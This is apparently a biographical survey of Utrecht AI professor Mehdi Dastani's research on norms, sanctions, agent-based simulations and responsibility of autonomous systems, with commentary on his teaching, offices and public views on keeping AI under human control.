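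In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) study a logic for granting actions to agents and revoking them. They cite a 2018 overview by Alechina, Logan and Dastani for earlier work on norms that prohibit actions, and show how revoking actions captures some of those ideas. In one example, two robots have to carry an oxygen tank to a patient without first crossing a warm balcony. The designer gives one robot the ability to turn right and, until they reach the patient, takes away the other's ability to turn left. Checking a given change is again fast, but deciding whether a suitable change of limited size exists is NP-complete, and so appears to be harder.

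### Sanctions that adjust while the system runs

A designer who can't calculate the right sanction in advance might learn it from experience. Roads were a natural test of this, since one of Dastani's projects already treated highways as organisations that monitor vehicles, change speed limits and issue penalties. With his Utrecht colleagues Davide Dell'Anna and Fabiano Dalpiaz, he first developed a system that revises norms while agents are acting under them (*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks*). It assumed that agents could not break the norms. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2019) dropped this assumption and adjusted the fines in *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences*.

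Their system uses a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another. For each context, such as heavy traffic with an obstacle, it learns from traffic data how often traffic meets the objectives set for the road when drivers obey a norm and when they violate it. The researchers tested two ways of using this knowledge. The "synergy" method determines only whether more or fewer violations would help, and moves to the nearest untried fine in that direction. The "sensitivity" method also estimates how large the change in violations has to be.

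Suppose traffic meets the objectives 90% of the time when drivers obey the norm and 40% when they don't, and that 60% currently violate it. The success rate is then 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%. To raise it to 80%, violations have to fall to 20%. In one population from the paper, 60% of drivers would pay a fine of up to 2 in order to speed, 30% would pay up to 3 and 10% would pay nothing. A fine of 3 leaves 30% with a reason to speed, and a fine of 4 leaves none. The sensitivity method gives a fine of 3, because 30% is closer than 0% to the 20% target. The share who actually speed may be lower, since dense traffic can prevent drivers from speeding even if they want to.

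The experiment simulated a two-lane ring road with 40 or 100 cars, with or without a stationary car in the outer lane. Each of these four contexts had its own fine of 0, 1, 2 or 3, giving 256 possible configurations. Three types of driver preferred to go fast and would pay fines of up to 2, up to 1 or nothing to do so, while a fourth type preferred to go slowly. The three populations were an even mix of types, one with 75% cautious drivers, and one in which 75% were the type willing to pay most. The researchers tested each population with speed limits of 3 and 8 metres per second, making six scenarios.

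The two objectives were for the average lap to take less than 2.5 times as long as on a free road and for fewer than 10% of cars to be at a standstill. Each method started once from every configuration and searched until it found one that met the scenario's threshold for success. Three simpler searches, used for comparison, ignored the traffic data when choosing what to try next.

| Method | Average steps, all scenarios | Average steps, worst scenario |
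|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 4.98 | 14.13 |
| Synergy | 14.73 | 50.00 |
| Simple search, 10 closest configurations | 31.48 | 59.44 |
| Simple search, 20 closest configurations | 36.25 | 52.48 |
| Simple search, total change in fines of up to 8 | 209.44 | 236.44 |

Dell'Anna and colleagues reported that their two methods took an average of 9.85 steps, compared with 92.39 for the three simple searches. Most of that gap comes from the last search in the table. Compared with the best simple search, the sensitivity method was about six times as fast, but the synergy method was slower in two of the six scenarios.

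Random guessing would have been a tougher benchmark in some cases. In one scenario, 65 of the 256 configurations met the threshold, so guessing without repetition would find one in about four tries on average. The sensitivity method took six steps, but these include backtracking, so the comparison is rough. The benefit of learning from the data is clearest when few configurations meet the threshold. Where only 17 did, guessing would take about 14 tries on average, while the sensitivity method took just over two steps.

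The best level of violation was sometimes above zero. With mostly cautious drivers and a limit of 3 metres per second (about 11 km/h), only 10 configurations met the threshold, and they required some drivers to break the limit in at least three of the four contexts. The system could change only the fine, so it could not apply the obvious remedy of raising the limit. It also had no objective for fairness. The researchers named their fast drivers "BraveRich", "BraveMiddleClass" and "BravePoor", and with a fine of 2, only the rich ones still had a reason to speed.

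Dell'Anna and his co-authors acknowledged that the experiment relied on perfect monitoring, a single norm and drivers who fit one of four known types. They proposed to combine the method with the earlier work on imperfect monitors, and to study several norms at once and agents that depart from their type. In a journal version, *Runtime revision of sanctions in normative multi-agent systems* (2020), Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz worked from an estimate of the agents' preferences. In the 2022 article with Alechina and Logan, which appeared after Dell'Anna had moved to Delft, Dell'Anna and his colleagues went beyond fines and used data from a running system to create and revise the prohibitions themselves, including their deadlines.

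## Full professor at Utrecht: group, teaching, offices and public statements, 2018 to 2026

Dastani became a full professor in 2018, while he was working on traffic norms with Dell'Anna and Dalpiaz. The date he took over the Intelligent Systems group from Meyer is less clear. His CV at Utrecht University has a single entry for the professorship and the chair, starting in 2018. A university profile for the Faculty of Science's twentieth anniversary gives 2018 for the professorship and 2022 for the succession. The later date is probably right for the chair, because the profile lists the two events separately, while the CV may put his current title next to the year he became professor.

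Utrecht University's *People* page for the group lists eight staff members (including Alechina and Logan) and fourteen doctoral students and postdocs in 2026. According to the anniversary profile, Utrecht has about five researchers in normative multi-agent systems thanks to Dastani, while most universities have only one. Dastani described the group's work more broadly in a December 2024 interview with ict-research.nl, naming four themes: knowledge representation and reasoning, reinforcement learning with several agents, agent-based modelling, and causal inference (working out what causes what).

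### Combining learning with reasoning

Dastani said in the same interview that his research had "slowly migrated" from logical models towards a combination of models and data. He told Utrecht University that he does not regret the years he spent on logic.

Dastani currently aims to develop a general framework that combines machine learning with deliberate reasoning, for agents that see only part of their surroundings and share them with other agents and people. He uses a coffee cup to illustrate what the combination should achieve. Someone who sees one concludes at once that it is probably fragile and needs careful handling. Programs now learn from data to recognise a cup, but the conclusion draws on knowledge about cups. Dastani considers connecting this kind of perception with knowledge in a principled way a major challenge.

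In Utrecht University's *Unboxing the black box of AI*, Dastani credits learning from data with many of AI's revolutionary applications, but says that AI is "much more than learning from patterns extracted from big data" and also needs rich ways to represent knowledge and correct ways to reason with it. Systems trained mainly on data have since become much better at reasoning, which weakens the argument that they need a separate component for it. The stronger argument for explicit goals and norms is now probably that people can inspect them more easily than a trained network.

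His recent papers, as listed by Utrecht University, cover several parts of this programme. In 2025 he published an article with Changxi Zhu and Shihan Wang on communication between reinforcement learning agents, and a paper with Annet Onnes and others on constructing Bayesian networks under qualitative constraints. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025), written with Sylvia Kerkhove and Alechina, is about causation among agents that choose strategies. The group lists Zhu, Onnes and Kerkhove among its doctoral students and postdocs. Another 2025 article and *Programming Smart Playtesting* (March 2026) are about software that tests computer games. Judging by their subjects, these papers supply components for the general framework, but not the framework itself.

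### Simulated populations in Virginia and The Hague

The group's largest experiments are agent-based simulations, in which an agent represents each member of a population. Dastani told ict-research.nl that one of them investigated the spread of COVID-19 in Virginia, "with 3 million residents". The published study, *A framework for modeling human behavior in large-scale agent-based epidemic simulations* (2023), which he wrote with de Mooij, Bhattacharya and others, reports 7,688,059 simulated people in 3,094,493 households, so he was probably thinking of the households.

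Earlier epidemic models had either many agents or agents that reason. One covered 300 million people but used fixed probabilities to determine who followed the rules, while another let agents decide for themselves but had only 1,000. The Virginia team wrote its agents in Sim-2APL, an adaptation of Dastani's language 2APL, and built a platform that spreads them over many processors and calculates who infects whom. Doubling the processor cores from 320 to 640 almost halved the running time for the whole state.

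Each agent starts with a weekly schedule of about 32 visits to work, shops and other places. When the state introduces a rule, the agent decides whether to comply. To comply, it may wear a mask or keep its distance during a visit, shorten the visit or stay at home. The decision depends partly on the agent's trust in the government and partly on what it has seen in the past 14 days, such as how many people at the same location wore masks or had symptoms. The model adds trust and the example of others to the reasons for complying that the norm-aware agent had in Dastani's earlier work.

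De Mooij and colleagues fitted the model to data on people's movements and confirmed infections in four counties, which they simulated with 119,087 agents. They then ran altered versions of the simulation to estimate how much each of nine executive orders from spring 2020 had helped.

The fit raises doubts about those estimates. The team used each county's 2016 vote to divide households into liberal and conservative, then fitted each group's average trust on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.0004 for liberals and 0.66 for conservatives, the opposite of what the team expected from the sources they cited. They concluded that people had overestimated the importance of party, or at least that party was not significant in their model.

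Another possible explanation is that the fitting procedure reduced liberals' trust almost to zero to match Charlottesville, the most liberal of the four counties, as closely as possible. People there were moving around more in June than before the pandemic, which the model could not reproduce because simulated agents can only drop activities from their schedules, not add them. Just over half of all the liberal agents in the fitting runs lived in Charlottesville.

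The number of infections was also uncertain, because few people could get a test in early 2020. In an earlier version, *Quantifying the Effects of Norms on COVID-19 Cases Using an Agent-Based Simulation* (2022), the team multiplied confirmed cases by 30, a figure it later called arbitrary. In the 2023 study, the fitting procedure produced a multiplier of 6. Even with that multiplier, the simulated epidemic grew exponentially, while recorded growth looked closer to linear. The study is good evidence that millions of reasoning agents can run in one simulation, but weaker evidence about which rules worked in Virginia.

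The next project dealt with The Hague Southwest, a district of some 80,000 inhabitants. The municipality wanted to reduce car use by introducing call-buses, which residents order when needed. Before investing, it wanted to know how people would respond. Dastani's group created 80,000 synthetic residents with realistic demographics and travel habits, and used them to look for factors that would encourage people to use the buses. Dastani did not tell ict-research.nl what these factors were.

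Building such a population is itself difficult. The usual methods start from detailed records of a sample of real people. *GenSynthPop* (2024), by De Mooij, Sonnenschein and colleagues including Dastani and Logan, presents a method that needs only aggregated data, such as neighbourhood totals. They tested it on this district and found that the synthetic residents accurately matched the real distributions of personal characteristics, households and locations. This makes the synthetic population a credible starting point, but the forecast also depends on how the agents choose between a car and a bus, which a match with population statistics can't confirm.

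### Teaching and academic offices

Dastani leads Utrecht's master's programme in Artificial Intelligence. He wants students to draw on psychology, philosophy and linguistics as well as computer science, and says the programme gives them "interdisciplinary skills and a moral compass". Utrecht University awarded him its senior teaching qualification in 2017. He continues to supervise doctoral research. According to Nima Motamed's *curriculum vitae*, Dastani, Alechina and Dragan Doder have advised Motamed since 2021 on logics for how agents revise their beliefs and intentions.

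His main offices are in multi-agent systems, a field he helped to build through workshops and summer schools. He was programme co-chair of its leading conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS), in 2018, and of PRIMA, a conference on the principles and practice of these systems, in 2019. He later co-edited the proceedings of AAMAS 2024 and of the 2025 European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. His CV also lists him as vice-chair of the European Association for Multi-Agent Systems and as a member of the editorial review board of the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. He is a EurAI Fellow, a title for people who have made significant, long-term contributions to AI in Europe.

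Since 2024 Dastani has represented the special interest group for AI within IPN, the national platform for Dutch computer science. He first appointed an advisory board of four AI researchers from different institutions. He told ict-research.nl that AI also involves the social sciences and humanities, which can make it hard for AI researchers and computer scientists to communicate. He wants the group to bring them together.

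He has argued for something similar at his own university, where he said he had been "fighting for some time" for a centre to connect and support everyone who works on AI. He told Utrecht University that its knowledge of AI is in danger of fragmenting across faculties and departments. He admitted that setting up such a centre was not straightforward, and said that it sometimes takes diplomacy and that sometimes "you have to stand for something and convince others to go along".

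One existing link between faculties is the focus area Human-centered Artificial Intelligence, which he chairs with Jan Broersen, his co-author on BOID and now a professor in Humanities. On 30 January 2026, it and two other focus areas held a national conference on autonomy at Utrecht's Railway Museum. In Utrecht University's *Reflection on National Conference "Autonomy in a Digital Era"*, Broersen and Dastani wrote that the audience had pressed technical researchers on the risks of their work and critics of AI on their technical assumptions.

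The closing panel discussed whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are autonomous. One speaker saw them mainly as tools that strengthen people who already have power. Another thought they could support their users' own autonomy. Both answers are mostly about people and leave open whether the models make choices in the sense that Dastani's definition of an agent requires. He and Broersen did not take a side, and wrote that the answer depends partly on values and partly on how far autonomy can technically be modelled.

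### Who is responsible when an AI system does harm?

Dastani's work on norms is about preventing unwanted behaviour. He and Vahid Yazdanpanah of the University of Southampton have also studied whom to hold responsible when prevention fails. Their *Responsibility of AI Systems* (2022) compares two kinds of answer to this question.

One, by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, starts from events. An event causes an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Suppose Billy and Sue each throw a stone at a bottle, and either stone would have broken it. Neither throw passes this test, because the bottle would have broken anyway. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other events would have to change before the outcome depended on the event in question. If that number is *k*, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). Here *k* is 1, so each throw is one-half responsible.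 With a third thrower, each throw would be one-third responsible.

Dastani and Yazdanpanah object that this ignores why an agent acted, including what it knew, what it wanted and which norms applied. They prefer an approach that Bulling and Dastani introduced in 2013, which starts from what agents could have done. Under this approach, a group is responsible for an outcome if the outcome occurred, the group could have prevented it whatever everyone else did, and no smaller part of the group could have done so.

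In their main example, two self-driving cars, blue and red, approach an intersection, and a pedestrian named Alice is in the way of both. Red can see her, but a building hides her from blue. If both drive on, one of them hits her. Neither car can protect her alone, because the other may still hit her. Together they can, so under the 2013 definition the pair is responsible.

In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues had added knowledge to the definition, so a car counts as able to prevent the accident only if it has a strategy that works given what it knows. The blue car has no such strategy unless the red car warns it. Dastani and Yazdanpanah reach the following verdicts for cases where both cars drive on.

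| Does red warn blue? | Which car hits Alice first? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Both cars, one-half each |
| No | Blue | The two cars as a group, but not blue individually |
| No | Red | Red alone |

The last two verdicts are hard to reconcile. In both cases red saw Alice, kept silent and drove on, and only the timing differs. If the outcome is that Alice gets hit, red could not have guaranteed her safety in either case, because blue might have hit her even after a warning. If the outcome is that red hits her, red could have prevented it by braking. So the result depends on how one describes the outcome, which the parties in a real case would have good reason to dispute.

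The paper also considers what might excuse a car. If its brakes fail and it has no room to turn, its driving software has no alternative and is not responsible. A lack of necessary information can also be an excuse, unless the car could have obtained it, for example by requesting it from the other car or a camera on the building.

Dastani and Yazdanpanah are less sure about preferences. A manufacturer may design a car to put its passengers' safety first, so that swerving into a roadblock is never an option. They ask whether this excuses the car for hitting Alice, and say only that it "may not be an ultimate reason" to do so. A firmer no seems justified, at least for the manufacturer, which could otherwise escape responsibility for an accident by programming the preference that led to it. Dastani and Yazdanpanah also leave open a similar question about norms, whether a law against leaving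 the road excuses a car that obeys it and hits someone.

They write that courts, not software, should settle such cases, but that courts will need automated tools to analyse complicated accidents. They also want AI systems to reason about their own responsibility before acting, and suggest using degrees of blame as a signal in reinforcement learning. That would be one concrete way to combine learning with reasoning, though here it is only a proposal.

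When many agents contribute to an outcome, the group's responsibility still has to be divided among its members, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In 2015, Yazdanpanah and Dastani proposed measuring each member's share by voting power in settings such as parliaments. Later versions borrow methods of fair division from economics. In the intersection example, however, the only agents are the cars' software, and the paper does not explain how responsibility passes from the software to the company that made it. *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, a position paper from the same year by Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, including Dastani, sets out a wider research agenda.

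### Public statements on control

In his public statements, Dastani puts more emphasis on the people and companies behind AI. He told Utrecht University that leaving Iran during the war had shaped his view of the world and made him alert to what is happening in it now. He said AI can bring great benefits but also "great dangers", such as the influence of big technology companies, addictive social media and the spread of false information. In the university's feature on black-box AI, he says humans must remain in control of the technology.

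His inaugural lecture, "Controllable Artificial Intelligence: A Human-centered Approach", is also about control, as is a recorded conference talk that Class Central lists as "Mastering Controllable AI: Ensuring Safe Autonomy". According to Utrecht University's speaker profile, *Prof. dr. Mehdi Dastani*, his general approach is to take theories that philosophers, economists and lawyers developed to understand and coordinate people, and use them to control autonomous systems.

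On 12 November 2026 he discussed these questions with the presenter Bram van Diemen in an overnight science broadcast on Dutch national radio. The headline of NPO Radio 1's *Hoogleraar kunstmatige intelligentie Mehdi Dastani* (2026) quotes him as saying, in translation, that "companies bear the responsibility to keep AI under control". In its summary, the broadcaster adds that there are enough ways to control and restrict AI, but that society first has to discuss them, and that the power of the big technology companies leaves no room for this discussion. The broadcaster also asks whether people could still stop using AI if they wanted to. These may well be Dastani's views, but the summary does not attribute them to him.

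His research suggests that giving companies this responsibility won't be enough. The agents in his models comply with a norm when someone can detect violations and the sanction outweighs the gain, and a company under commercial pressure would probably behave similarly. Someone outside the companies would then have to monitor them and impose sanctions.

NPO Radio 1 also quotes him on emotions. He said that a fast heartbeat, sweaty hands and other bodily reactions help people focus at tense moments, and that "AI can't do that." AI doesn't have these reactions, but it might still be able to focus without them, since the model of emotions he developed with Steunebrink and Meyer was meant to help agents without bodies narrow their options.
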